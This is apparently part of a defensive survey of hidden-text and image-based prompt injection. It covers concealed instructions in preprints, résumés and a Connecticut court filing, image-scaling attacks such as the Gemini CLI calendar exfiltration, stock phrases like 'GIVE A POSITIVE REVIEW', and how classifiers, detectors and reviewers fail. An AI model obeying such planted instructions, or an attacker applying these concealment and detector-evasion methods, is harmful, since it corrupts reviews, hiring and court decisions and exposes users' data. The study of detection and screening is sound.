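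Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it with artificial attacks inserted into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic made changes in response, the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks included a set that Anthropic had never seen.

Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection directly. Its testers made ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios that they had withheld from Anthropic. Some tasks gave the agent text, while others required it to work from browser screenshots, where any instruction on the page reaches the model as text embedded in an image. A successful attack could have leaked private data or led to fraud.

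None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with the automated reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 19.03% succeeded without it. Anthropic reports that OpenAI's models were more vulnerable in the browser tasks. It also notes that OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before the results came out.

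The Claude results are better evidence about the models than about auto mode, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded even with permission checks switched off. The OpenAI results are better evidence that an automated reviewer can help, since switching it on prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that succeeded without it. Neither set of results covers attackers who adapt to their target. The testers had refined their attacks against an older Claude model that was not in the comparison. The 720 attempts covered only 72 scenarios, which makes them less informative than 720 different attacks would be.

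Within weeks, Johann Rehberger, who made the speech-bubble image in 2023, reported an attack that he said got past auto mode about 80% of the time. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, described him as one of the most credible researchers in the field. The attack shows that auto mode can approve harmful actions when the agent misunderstands its surroundings. It does not contradict the results from Trajectory Labs, because it did not rely on the model obeying a planted instruction. Rehberger recommends running agents in an isolated environment with restricted network access and no access to passwords, and Willison agrees. These limits reduce the damage even if neither a person nor a classifier recognises the attack.

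According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November 2026 auto mode was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, with a few exceptions. The user is now mainly a backstop. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the software goes back to asking her for approval. These prompts should be fewer and more likely to matter, which should help her pay attention, but she will not see harmful actions that the classifier allows.

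## Hidden text found in papers, résumés and court filings

Researchers, job applicants and litigants have submitted files for review that contained text meant only for a model. In nearly all known cases, the text was in a PDF's text layer, so software could extract it exactly even where the page looked blank.

### Instructions to AI reviewers

Peer reviewers advise journals and conferences on which papers to accept, and some use a model to help review them. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that researchers were hiding instructions to such models in preprints, papers posted online before peer review. *Cientistas ocultam comandos de IA em artigos para obter boas avaliações*, a summary of the report in the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante, says the authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries and that most of the papers were in computer science. The authors hid the instructions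 in white or tiny lettering. One paper had 186 words of instructions in the space after a full stop.

In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) searched the preprint site arXiv for phrases such as "GIVE A POSITIVE REVIEW" and found 18 of these papers, one more than Nikkei. Ten contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained instructions on what the review should include, such as "very minor and easily fixable" weaknesses. The prompts in seven papers were identical, which suggests that authors copied them from one another. According to Superinteressante, the practice seems to have started after an Nvidia researcher suggested it on social media in November 2024.

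Lin calls his count a lower bound. A keyword search finds only the wordings the searcher thinks of, and authors could include an instruction in the review copy and remove it before posting the paper publicly.

Some people defended the instructions as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin doubts this, because a trap would not need to favour the author. It could, for example, tell the model to review a different paper.

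Lin found no cases in published papers in 2025, but some had appeared by late 2026. Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by journal after investigation* describes an article in a Taylor & Francis biomechanics journal whose data availability statement contained instructions in tiny white letters. The authors admitted adding them to the revised manuscript. Nobody at the journal stopped the article, and the publisher investigated only after readers complained.

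Nick Brown, who investigates problems in published research, found another case while searching Google Scholar for such phrases out of curiosity. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that he searched a preprint's PDF for the word "Ignore" and zoomed in on a tiny text box inside a figure, where the letters were exactly the same colour as the graph. The journal version lacks the text box, which fits Lin's suspicion that authors clean up their papers before publication.

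### Conferences that hid their own text

Hidden instructions in a paper can influence a review only if someone gives the paper to a model. In July 2025, Lin compared publishers' policies and found that Elsevier banned AI from peer review, while Springer Nature and Wiley allowed limited use if reviewers disclosed it.

In 2026 two large machine-learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, enforced their restrictions on reviewers' use of AI by hiding instructions in the papers they sent out for review. The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026) says the NeurIPS instructions told a model to include phrases such as "The claims of the paper" in its review. Organisers could then search the reviews for these phrases. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, says it identified hundreds of reviewers who had used AI against the rules.

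ICML requires authors to review other people's papers (Semafor, *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*), so it could punish reviewers by rejecting their own papers. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues announced in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) that the conference had rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 398 reviewers had violated its LLM policies.

This is unusually good evidence from real work that hidden text can change what a model writes and that people will pass on the result. The reviewers who were caught apparently noticed neither the instruction in the paper nor its effect on the review. The count leaves out anyone whose model did not follow the instruction or who rewrote the telltale phrases. However, a model may be more likely to include a harmless phrase than to praise a bad paper. When Lin explicitly asked a model for a negative review, the hidden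 instructions made no difference.

Some NeurIPS reviewers did find the text. Sören Auer sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents, which makes some hidden text visible. He rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the instruction, then withdrew his objection when he found hidden text in a second paper. Sara Atito found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed. The organisers told reviewers who contacted them not to penalise the papers.

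Neither conference's trap protects a model from instructions that authors plant. Lin recommends that submission systems screen for them automatically, for example by comparing a file's text layer with OCR of the page. Screening matters more when the conference itself uses a model. AAAI, another AI conference, began with its 2026 meeting to give every paper an AI-generated review alongside the human ones.

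### Keywords hidden in résumés

In the largest study of hidden text in real documents, *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company, dating from 2019 to 2025. Their software flagged 2,030, about 1%.

More than 90% of these had only hidden keywords or other professional content, such as lists of skills, invented experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement. The published shares imply that about 140 résumés, roughly 1 in 1,400, contained an instruction such as "Hire Me".

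The software looked for text smaller than 4 points, text close to the background colour, and text that left almost no mark on the displayed page. A language model then judged whether each hidden passage was an attempt to manipulate screening or an accident, such as a leftover piece of a watermark. The researchers checked a sample themselves but did not test what recruiters noticed, so "hidden" means that the text met these technical criteria.

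They describe the 1% as a lower bound, but that sample suggests about one in seven flagged résumés was a false alarm. They also read 100 résumés that had passed both this detector and a second one, and found no hidden text. With a sample that small, up to about 3% of the passed résumés could still contain some, so the true rate could be well above 1%.

Applicants hid keywords before employers commonly used language models, probably to influence ordinary keyword searches. In the dataset that goes back to 2019, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025.

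The study did not measure whether the hidden text helped anyone get a job. *ResumeShield* (2026), which introduces a set of tests for résumé-screening systems, cites experiments in which planted self-promotion improved a candidate's ranking when applicants were similarly qualified and few of them did it. The advantage collapsed when the practice became widespread.

Zhang and colleagues also tested three general detectors that analyze only the wording. Two of them found 5 and 7 of 100 altered résumés. The third found 87 but also flagged nearly all of the 9,900 harmless ones. Once software has extracted the text, a hidden line reading "Python, Java, SQL" looks like any other line in a programmer's résumé, so a detector needs data on whether the line was visible on the page.

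HireEZ now uses both of the study's detectors in its product. The main one takes 1.35 seconds per résumé and costs about a hundredth of a cent. A person only needs to look at the passages the software flags.

### White space in a court filing

On 24 July 2026 a man representing himself in a lawsuit against the New York Bariatric Group filed two documents in Connecticut Superior Court with hidden text instructing any AI model reviewing the filing to make its output agree with him. According to Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), Judge Walter Spader was working through the case on paper when he noticed odd stretches of white space and looked more closely.

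*Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) gives the size of the white type as 3 points, while Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One* gives it as 4. The court's decision, quoted at length in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026), describes the type only as "tiny-point type".

The judge found the text because he noticed that the layout differed from the plaintiff's other filings. He could not have read white letters on a white printout. A more careful person could have put the same words in a margin or between existing lines without leaving a gap.

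After the court warned the plaintiff about concealed text, he hid more, including the message "hi:) i hope yo ucant see me". He claimed he had been checking whether the court used AI to read his filings, and said the later messages were a joke. The judge did not believe the first explanation. On 6 August, the judge revoked the plaintiff's right to file electronically, so he must now bring every document to the courthouse on paper.

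Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review filings, so the instruction had no effect on the case. The judge punished the attempt because opposing lawyers or anyone else might have given the document to a model. The Insider's *Житель Коннектикута (США) спрятал в судебных документах невидимые инструкции для ИИ* reports that the news site 404 Media gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a ruling, and ChatGPT ruled against the plaintiff. Asked about hidden instructions, ChatGPT replied that it had noticed and ignored them. This was a single test, and asking about hidden instructions may have prompted that reply.

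Mondaq reports that in May 2026 Galileu, an AI system used by Brazilian labour courts, flagged a similar hidden instruction before the model processed it. A court fined the two lawyers responsible 10% of the amount in dispute, about US$16,000.

Mondaq also describes a December 2025 demonstration in which hidden text worked. Researchers at the security company PromptArmor disguised the text as a witness's words in a document, which they gave to Vincent, an AI legal research assistant. When they asked Vincent for quotations from the document, a false login screen appeared over the chat. A lawyer might have found this odd, but might also have entered a password. The company that runs Vincent has since fixed the flaw.

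After the Connecticut decision, Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* advised litigators to inspect filings and evidence for invisible text. Checking is easy once somebody is suspicious. Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case* describes copying the heading and first paragraph into a word processor, which revealed the hidden words. Few lawyers will do this for every paragraph of a thousand-page file, so checking a file that long would need software.

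### A sixth answer on a five-question quiz

In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) tested hidden text that did not look like an attack. He prepared two versions of an algebra quiz that looked the same on the page, with five questions and an optional challenge. In one version, the text layer also contained a sixth problem, which asked for the solution of t² − 11t + 24 = 0. He gave each version to two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, and asked for a complete answer sheet.

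Both assistants solved only the visible problems in the ordinary version. In the altered version, both also solved the hidden one correctly (t = 3 or t = 8). The text layer contained other additions, including a request for the assistant to identify itself and another involving a cryptographic signature, but neither complied.

The assistants resisted the additions that looked like commands to an AI but accepted one that looked like part of the assignment. Codex wrote that it was treating embedded notes to an AI as content, not instructions. A model might likewise accept a skill listed in a résumé's hidden text, because it looks like the information the model is supposed to use.

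A teacher could have noticed the extra answer on the answer sheet, and both assistants mentioned that the extra problem was not on the visible page. Hidden text is harder to notice from the output when it only changes the tone of a summary or a candidate's score. Howard ran each assistant once on each version and did not control how it processed the PDF, so his test shows that an assistant can answer a hidden problem but not how often this happens.

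### Attempts that nobody finds

These cases show that hidden text can get past people who read documents normally. They don't show how often it succeeds, because nobody knows how many attempts went undetected or how many of those affected a decision. The known cases may also be unusually clumsy, since several papers contained stock phrases that a search engine could find and the Connecticut plaintiff left gaps on the page.

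Lin cites a 2024 experiment in which planted text raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99, but current models are probably harder to influence this way. In the résumé study, software checked every file, so the findings don't rely on chance discoveries, but the researchers had no record of which applicants advanced.

The conferences could better measure what people notice because the organisers knew which papers contained hidden text. Like the artificial threats in airport X-rays, these papers could have provided a rough hit rate. NeurIPS could count the reviewers who reported the text, though some may have noticed it without reporting it.

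### When the page reaches the model as a picture

If a system gives the model a picture of the page and the hidden text is exactly the same white as the background, neither a person nor the model can read it. Software that extracts the text layer picks up every character regardless of colour. Harris Beach Murtha's alert says that OCR does this, but OCR works from the picture, so it can't recover the text either.

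Off-white letters like those in Goodside's square can survive the conversion because their pixels still differ from the background. Whether the model can read very small text may depend on the resolution of the conversion, which the reviewer never sees. A capital letter in 3-point type is about 0.7 millimetres tall, or roughly 9 pixels at 300 dots per inch but only 3 at 100, which is too few to tell most letters apart.

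Printing and scanning a document also removes the original text layer, so making the Connecticut plaintiff file on paper stops him from hiding white text in his filings. According to The Insider, he pointed out that he could still print text in light grey and the court would scan it in. Very pale letters might be lost in printing or scanning, but somewhat darker ones would become part of the image.

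A scan has no text layer unless OCR software adds one, and that layer contains only what the software recognised. If it missed the grey words, a reviewer who searched or copied the text would find nothing wrong, while a multimodal model looking at the scan might still read them. Conversely, a reviewer may find an alarming instruction in a PDF's text layer that never reached the model because the system sent only pictures of the pages. Reviewers therefore need to know which form of the document the model received to choose the right check.

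Both of the résumé study's detectors start from text that software extracts from the PDF, so neither would find an instruction that was part of a picture. The 1% figure therefore doesn't measure how many applicants hide text in images. Known cases involving pixels may be scarce because text layers are easier to use, or only because they are easier to search. Brown found the instruction in the preprint's figure because its authors had left it as a text box. If they had saved the whole figure as a picture, his search for "Ignore" would have found nothing, and he would have had no reason to zoom in.

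## Tests of previews and contrast enhancement

Reviewers sometimes miss embedded text because their software shows a different image from the one the model receives. A model-input preview fixes this by displaying the image after all resizing and conversion. If the text is on the screen but too faint to see, the reviewer needs contrast enhancement instead. Anyone can calculate how these tools change an image, but there is far less evidence on how much they help reviewers.

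### How the two images come to differ

Two programs may decode the same image file into different pixels. According to Anthropic, Claude accepts animated files but uses only the first frame. A reviewer who watches the animation therefore sees frames the model never receives and may miss the first one. Cameras often store a photograph sideways with metadata recording which way is up, and some image-viewing programs ignore that metadata.

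Transparent areas have no colour, so software has to fill them in, a step called flattening. White letters on a transparent area are invisible in a viewer with a white background but stand out if the model's software flattens the image onto black. The software may then crop the image, resize it or cut it into pieces, so a preview taken before the last of these steps can still differ from what the model receives.

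Resizing has received the most attention. In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits reported, in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, that images that look harmless at full size can reveal instructions when an AI product shrinks them. It demonstrated this on several Google products and on Genspark, an AI agent service. In Gemini CLI, Google's command-line tool, the user saw no preview of the image, and the hidden instruction led the model to send calendar data to an outside email address. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size original, not the smaller version that the model received.

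Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads so that software never has to shrink them. If a product does transform images, the company recommends always showing the user what the model sees, even in command-line tools. It considers the strongest measure to be requiring the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. In the Gemini CLI demonstration, the settings approved every action automatically. Confirmation would have let the user refuse, although most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command when they had that chance.

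### What OpenAI and Anthropic do now

Both companies have made it easier to avoid hidden resizing. OpenAI's image guide says that GPT-6 Astra keeps an image's original dimensions by default, except for images more than 65,535 pixels wide or tall. The model rejects images that need more than 30,000 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, or about 31 million pixels. Older models and lower detail settings still shrink images. GPT-5.4, for example, normally reduces them to 2,500 patches.

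Claude shrinks large images by default, but Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* describes an optional setting that rejects them instead. The setting doesn't cover PDF pages, which Anthropic's servers convert to images at dimensions the user can't control. For agents, Anthropic's earlier *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* warned that the service shrank oversized screenshots before passing them to Claude 4.6 models. According to the newer guide, the service now rejects such screenshots, so developers have to resize them in their own software, where they could also show the resized versions to a reviewer.

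The rules make a large difference to small print. The table applies them to an A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch and saved at 2,480 by 3,508 pixels. The last column gives the approximate height of a capital letter in 3-point type, one of the sizes reported for the hidden text in the Connecticut court filing.

| Model and setting | Image the model receives | Height of a 3-point capital |
|---|---|---|
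| GPT-6 Astra, default | 2,480 × 3,508 | 9 pixels |
| Claude, high-resolution models | 1,623 × 2,296 | 6 pixels |
| Claude, standard models | 924 × 1,307 | 3 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, low detail | 362 × 512 | 1 pixel |

A model might read the letters in the first row but could not read those in the last. A reviewer who approves a page for two models may therefore need two previews. Settings that help a model read ordinary documents also help it read hidden text. OpenAI's *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding* recommends full detail for small labels and low-contrast scans because small details tend to degrade first when an image shrinks.

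Neither company's image guide describes a preview of the processed picture. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the resized dimensions, and so does the error message when Claude rejects an image, but a reviewer can't tell from the dimensions whether writing has appeared.

Developers can build their own preview for Claude. Before sending each image, they would convert, rotate and resize it, using Anthropic's published code to calculate the right size. They would also turn on the setting that rejects any image the service would have to shrink. The reviewer could then look at the same picture the model receives, apart from an empty strip that the service may add at the right and bottom edges. Anthropic recommends resizing in advance so that the coordinates Claude returns line up with the image, but resizing in advance works equally well for inspection.

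Sending the original and imitating the company's resizing for the reviewer is less reliable. Anthropic's guide gives the final dimensions but not the exact method of calculating the new pixels, and Trail of Bits found that software libraries implement the same method differently. The reviewer's copy could therefore look clean when the company's resized image does not.

Some models receive one image as several pictures. Cohere, another AI company, says that at high detail its service cuts an image into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels and adds a small version of the whole image. In its example, a very large image becomes eight tiles and an overview. A faithful preview would have to show all nine pictures, because large, soft letters may be readable only in the overview and fine print only in a tile.

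Keeping images at full size creates a different problem for the reviewer. An image of 31 million pixels would fill about 15 high-definition screens. If her browser shrinks it to fit one, the model receives detail that she can't see, even though the file is unchanged. To see that detail, she would have to scroll through the image at full size, which few moderators have time to do.

### Stretching the contrast

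A preview does nothing for Goodside's white square, but contrast stretching can help. It spreads the grey levels in an image over the full range from 0 to 255. Software finds the darkest level (the minimum) and the lightest (the maximum), then recalculates every pixel:

output = 255 × (input − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Suppose an image contains only writing at level 250 on a white background at 255. Stretching the contrast to the full range turns the letters black, since 255 × (250 − 250) / 5 = 0, and leaves the background white, since 255 × (255 − 250) / 5 = 255. The contrast ratio rises from about 1.04:1 to 21:1, and the reviewer can read the text as easily as print of the same size.

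For colour images, software should stretch the contrast of red, green and blue separately. Writing that matches its background in brightness but not in colour disappears when software converts the image to grey.

A single black pixel anywhere in the image cancels the effect, because the minimum becomes 0 and the formula leaves the letters at 255 × 250 / 255 = 250. Software can ignore the darkest and lightest 1% of pixels, which solves the problem for a stray speck but not for a photograph or a page of ordinary black type. Stretching a whole image is therefore useful mainly for images that look almost blank.

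The remedy is to divide the image into small tiles and treat each one separately. The black pixel then affects only its own tile, and the pale letters in all the others turn black again. In practice, software often uses adaptive histogram equalisation, which counts how many pixels in a tile have each grey level. It then gives each pixel an output proportional to the share of pixels that are at least as dark. If the letters at level 250 cover 5% of a tile, they become 255 × 0.05, or about 13, and the background stays at 255. (Real programs also blend neighbouring tiles to avoid visible seams.)

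Adaptive histogram equalization exaggerates tiny variations in nearly uniform tiles, so most programs add a clip limit. They cap the pixel count for each grey level at some multiple of the average count and spread the excess evenly over all 256 levels. This restricts how far apart two similar levels can move. The table shows the effect of different limits on the same tile.

| Clip limit | Level of the letters | Contrast ratio with white |
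|---|---|---|
| No enhancement | 250 | 1.04:1 |
| No limit | 13 | 19:1 |
| 40 times the average | 211 | 1.5:1 |
| 4 times the average | 246 | 1.08:1 |

A low limit keeps a photograph looking natural but leaves hidden text almost as faint as it was. A reviewer looking for that text needs a high limit, or one she can raise, even though it makes the photograph look unnatural.

Radiologists already use this kind of filter. Intelerad's *Enhancing the Edges or Contrast in Images*, a manual for an X-ray viewer, describes contrast-limited equalisation as a menu option. Users can't save, print or export the filtered view. A moderation tool would do better to save it, because a reviewer who rejects an image that looks blank will have to show somebody why.

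### Noise, false alarms and time

In the example of white paper with pale writing, stretching multiplied a difference of 5 grey levels by 51, to 255. It multiplies every other difference by 51 too. Neighbouring pixels at 254 and 255 become 204 and 255, so noise of a single grey level becomes clearly visible speckle. JPEG compression, scanner noise and paper texture can all produce differences of that size. Watermarks and print showing through from the back of a page also become more prominent.

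After stretching, the letters still differ from the background five times as much as the speckle does, because stretching multiplies both differences by the same amount. Stretching overcomes the limits of the reviewer's eyes and screen but can't separate writing from noise of the same strength. Large letters may still be recognisable in such noise, since the eye can follow a shape through it, but small ones would be unreadable.

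When more marks are visible, a reviewer has more reasons to flag a harmless image. In the résumé study, some text that met the technical criteria for hidden text was only a watermark remnant. But if enhancement makes the words fully readable, the reviewer can tell a stock-photo agency's name from an instruction to a model. False alarms should therefore rise most for images in which the reviewer can see lines or blotches but can't make out any words.

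In an invented example, 100 of a million uploads contain faint text, and reviewers catch 3 of them while flagging 1% of the harmless images. With an enhanced view, they catch 57 but flag 2% of the harmless images. Rechecking the 10,000 additional false alarms takes about 7 shifts at 1,500 images a shift. If the enhanced view takes an extra 5 seconds per image, using it for every upload adds another 174 shifts, far more than the rechecking does.

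A single contrast setting may not reveal all the hidden writing in an image. Michel, Koller and colleagues (2007), in *Do "image enhancement" functions really enhance x-ray image interpretation?*, tested filters for airport baggage screening. One filter brightened the image to show screeners details in dark areas, but it made details in light areas harder to see. Likewise, brightening an image to reveal near-black writing on black makes near-white writing on white harder to see, unless the software adjusts each area separately.

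### Software that detects resizing manipulation

Software can also check whether someone has designed an image to change when shrunk. Most of this work predates current multimodal models and concerned classifiers that shrank every image to a small fixed size, often 224 by 224 pixels.

In *Adversarial Preprocessing* (2020), Quiring, Klein and colleagues analysed why shrinking an image can change what it shows. Common resizing methods give some pixels far more weight than others, so a few altered pixels that are barely visible at full size can dominate the small version. One way to prevent this is to weight all pixels equally. Another is to repair the influential pixels using their neighbours before shrinking the image.

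Detection can reveal attacks that prevention would block without anyone noticing. *Decamouflage* (Kim, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector that combines three checks by majority vote. The first shrinks the image, enlarges it again and measures how much it has changed. The second applies a filter that tends to bring out the hidden picture. The third looks for regular patterns in the image's frequency spectrum, which describes how quickly brightness varies across the image.

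The researchers chose the detector's thresholds on one collection of photographs and tested them on another. When they set the thresholds without using any altered images, the detector was 99.8% accurate. It missed 0.3% of altered images, wrongly flagged 0.1% of ordinary ones and took less than 0.2 seconds per image on a personal computer. At those rates, if a million uploads included 100 altered images, it would catch almost all of them but also flag about 1,000 harmless ones. These results are far better than any human results in this area, but they apply only to the kind of alteration the researchers tested.

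In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) later retested Decamouflage's frequency check on its own and got 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. Ordinary photographs can also contain regular patterns, such as a car's radiator grille. The researchers' own frequency checks looked for patterns only where resizing manipulation should produce them, which requires knowing the size to which the software will shrink the image.

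When the whole picture changed, the best check was 100% accurate. The test used only about 290 ordinary photographs, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1%, or 10,000 in a million uploads. When only a small mark in one corner changed, the best check was 89.8% accurate. Half of the test images were unaltered, so it caught about 81% of the altered ones. A line of hidden text would probably be closer to the second case.

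The frequency checks also failed against an attacker who knew about them. In one test, their accuracy fell to about 50% while the altered images still fooled the classifier 98% of the time. Quiring and colleagues argue that pixel checks are much harder to evade, at least when the whole picture changes, and recommend using both kinds of check together. A newer detector, *DE-FIVE* (2026), also uses frequency information to look for malicious image prompts in general.

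### A newer check that compares sizes

Weighting every pixel equally when shrinking an image doesn't prevent every change of meaning. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested images in which the shapes of letters blend into foliage, fabric and other busy textures. Models usually failed to read the words at 512 by 512 pixels but could often read them after the image was shrunk to 64 by 64. The letters remain after equal weighting because they are part of the picture's broad pattern of light and dark.

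Five simple countermeasures, including equal-weight resizing, blurring and JPEG compression, barely changed the attack's success rate, which was 68% without them and 67% to 69% with them.

The researchers then built ScaleGuard, which has a model read the image at its normal size and in nine smaller versions. It rejects an image if text that is absent at the normal size appears consistently in the smaller ones. ScaleGuard cut the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. After the attacker adapted to ScaleGuard for one round, the rate was 42.5% without the detector and 15.0% with it. Under stricter scoring, success rates were much lower both with and without ScaleGuard, which still cut them by more than half.

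ScaleGuard rejected none of the 70 ordinary images in the main test, but with so few images, the true rate of false alarms could be about 4%. ScaleGuard also needs ten readings per image, and Zhao, Ji and colleagues don't report how long these take.

The attack's average success rate against four commercial models fell from 58.75% at 64 pixels to 17.68% at 128 and 5.60% at 336. Current services rarely shrink an image that far before a model receives it, although a company's own software might when making thumbnails. The researchers don't claim that people can't see the writing. They defined success by what models could read, and participants in the DecoyBench experiment read soft, shaded letters at both large and small sizes. A small preview beside the full-size image might therefore be enough for a reviewer to notice these words.

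### Images that defeat both views

A preview shows the reviewer what the model receives, and contrast enhancement often makes text readable that would otherwise be too faint. Neither helps much when the reviewer overlooks text that is already readable.

Both tools also work only if the text becomes legible at some setting. Cisco's researchers reported images containing text that some models could read but people could not. Enhancing such an image might reveal a smudge or a patch of grain, much like compression artifacts. To keep the attack out, a reviewer would have to reject every image with such marks, which would also block many harmless uploads.

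A hurried moderator may not open an additional view, so a tool could automatically show the enhanced view beside the original, either every time or only when the two differ markedly. The second option saves time, but an attacker can try to keep the difference below the software's threshold.

People may also trust a view too much, as they did with the new Magentic-UI interface. A reviewer who finds nothing in an enhanced image could be overconfident, especially if the clip limit was too low to reveal the hidden text.

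### No comparison with real reviewers

No published experiment appears to have measured how well reviewers find embedded text with and without a preview or an enhanced view. Document forensics seems to have the same gap, although examiners have long used filters to bring out faded or erased writing. The accuracy figures for Decamouflage and the later detectors are for software working alone.

Researchers could adapt a method from medical imaging. Olsson (2010), in *How does image-enhancing software affect the detection performance in computed tomography?*, placed artificial low-contrast objects in noisy scans and tested how well people detected them in processed and unprocessed versions. The test used a two-alternative forced choice, which measures sensitivity without depending on how readily each person reports seeing an object.

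For hidden text, a forced-choice test would show which filter settings make letters of a given size and contrast readable. Researchers would need a second experiment to measure how reviewers perform in a queue, where they see one image at a time and most images contain no hidden text. This experiment would randomly assign reviewers to the ordinary display, an optional enhanced view or an enhanced view that appears automatically. Researchers would have to record hits, false alarms, time per image and how often reviewers open the optional view. The harmless images should include JPEGs, scans and watermarked photographs, because a test with only clean white backgrounds would make contrast stretching look better than it is.

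## Tests of showing reviewers the extracted text

A tool can also list the words in an image, so reviewers don't have to find faint or tiny writing themselves. No published experiment appears to have measured how many injected instructions reviewers catch with and without such a list. But researchers have tested the tools that would produce the list, and studies of radiologists give some idea of how reviewers would use it.

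The list, or transcript, could come from an OCR program, a separate multimodal model, or the model that will act on the image.

### OCR programs and separate models

Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, compared 17 systems on 175 pages from the archives of Uruguay's dictatorship. Most of the pages were typewritten, and microfilming had degraded them. The usual measure of accuracy is the character error rate (CER):

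CER = (wrong characters + missing characters + added characters) / characters in the correct text

The table shows four of the systems.

| System | Type | Median CER | Mean CER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 with reasoning | General multimodal model | 1.7% | 11.2% |
| Surya-OCR | Multimodal model specialised in reading | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| docTR | OCR program | 5.7% | 10.2% |
| Tesseract | OCR program | 11.9% | 20.9% |

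Qwen did best on a typical page, but its mean error is much higher than its median because it failed badly on a few pages. Some multimodal models left out large parts of a document or got stuck repeating the same text.

Even a low character error rate (CER) doesn't guarantee that the extracted text will include a hidden instruction. If a page of 3,000 characters includes a 50-character instruction, a transcript that omits the instruction and gets everything else right has a CER of 1.7%, the same as Qwen's median.

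OCR programs mostly fail by misreading characters or missing text. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) tested how much this matters by giving models questions as images. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 52.3 when it read the images itself but 33.2 when it worked from Tesseract's transcripts, so Tesseract must have lost a lot that the model could read. With transcripts from PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, a multimodal model specialised in reading, the score rose to 56.0. The security company DeepKeep (2026) claims that commercial models read instructions in images that its OCR scans missed.

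Multimodal models also miss text in images. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) asked models to extract any text from images on which the researchers had overlaid instructions. Most models detected the text more than 80% of the time, which could still mean missing it in almost one image in five.

The models also invent plausible text, which OCR programs rarely do. Gardella and colleagues told the models to mark unreadable passages as illegible, but most filled one such passage with likely-sounding words. Some added names to lists of people, and others replaced one person or country with another, usually where the print was clear. A reviewer who checks a payee's name against a transcript could therefore approve a name that isn't on the invoice.

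Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, measured a milder version of this problem. They altered about 5% of the characters in 1,455 one-page documents, turning "problem" into "prbolem", for example, and printed the results clearly. On the English pages, the alterations raised the word error rate by less than 0.8 percentage points for two OCR programs and by up to 6.9 points for general multimodal models. When one specialised model, olmOCR-2-7B, misread words with scrambled letters, 58.6% of its mistakes restored the original spelling. The OCR programs never did this, and neither did one of the multimodal models, Gemini 3 Flash.

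Correcting a misspelled instruction would not harm a reviewer, but the alterations also increased errors on words that the researchers had not changed. Qwen3-VL-4B made errors on these words up to 7.3 times as often as on the original pages.

### Text that one system reads and another misses

A transcript contains the text one system found in an image, but the reviewer needs to know what a different system will find. Their results can differ a great deal when the text is faint.

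*Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* (Ide, Yamada et al., 2026) tested four open models on single words at various sizes and contrasts. Accuracy rose steeply over a narrow range of contrast, and where that range fell depended on the model and the font size. The models are now old and had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so their limits are weak evidence about current systems. The variation between models is more likely to persist, because they still differ in how they process images and in their training data.

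Suppose the extractor can read text down to a contrast ratio of 1.2:1 and the acting model can read it down to 1.05:1. An instruction at 1.1:1 would reach the model but not appear in the transcript. If the limits were reversed, the transcript would include text the model couldn't read, which would waste some of the reviewer's time but omit nothing the model could read. An organisation should therefore prefer the most sensitive extractor it can get, even if it produces more false alarms.

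Text size affects extraction as well. *Hawkeye* (Tang and Shin, 2026) found that models' reading begins to deteriorate at a text height of about 5 pixels for clean digital text, but at about 20 pixels in real-world video. Tang and Shin filmed objects while moving away, and the text in the later frames was too degraded for OCR to detect. The extractor must also receive the image at the same size as the acting model does.

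A model may read the same image differently when it transcribes it for a reviewer and when it later acts on it. Tang and Shin gave each model one attempt, with no chance to reason or zoom in. They note that reasoning improves some commercial models' reading of degraded text but can take one to seven minutes per image. A quick transcript may therefore omit words that an agent finds later when it enlarges part of a screenshot.

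Combining several extractors would reduce the amount of text missed. If two systems each missed 20% of embedded text and their misses were independent, together they would miss 4%. The real figure would be higher, since very faint text is hard for every system. Gardella and colleagues saw hints that OCR programs and multimodal models fail in different places, which would favour combining the two types, but they say this needs more testing.

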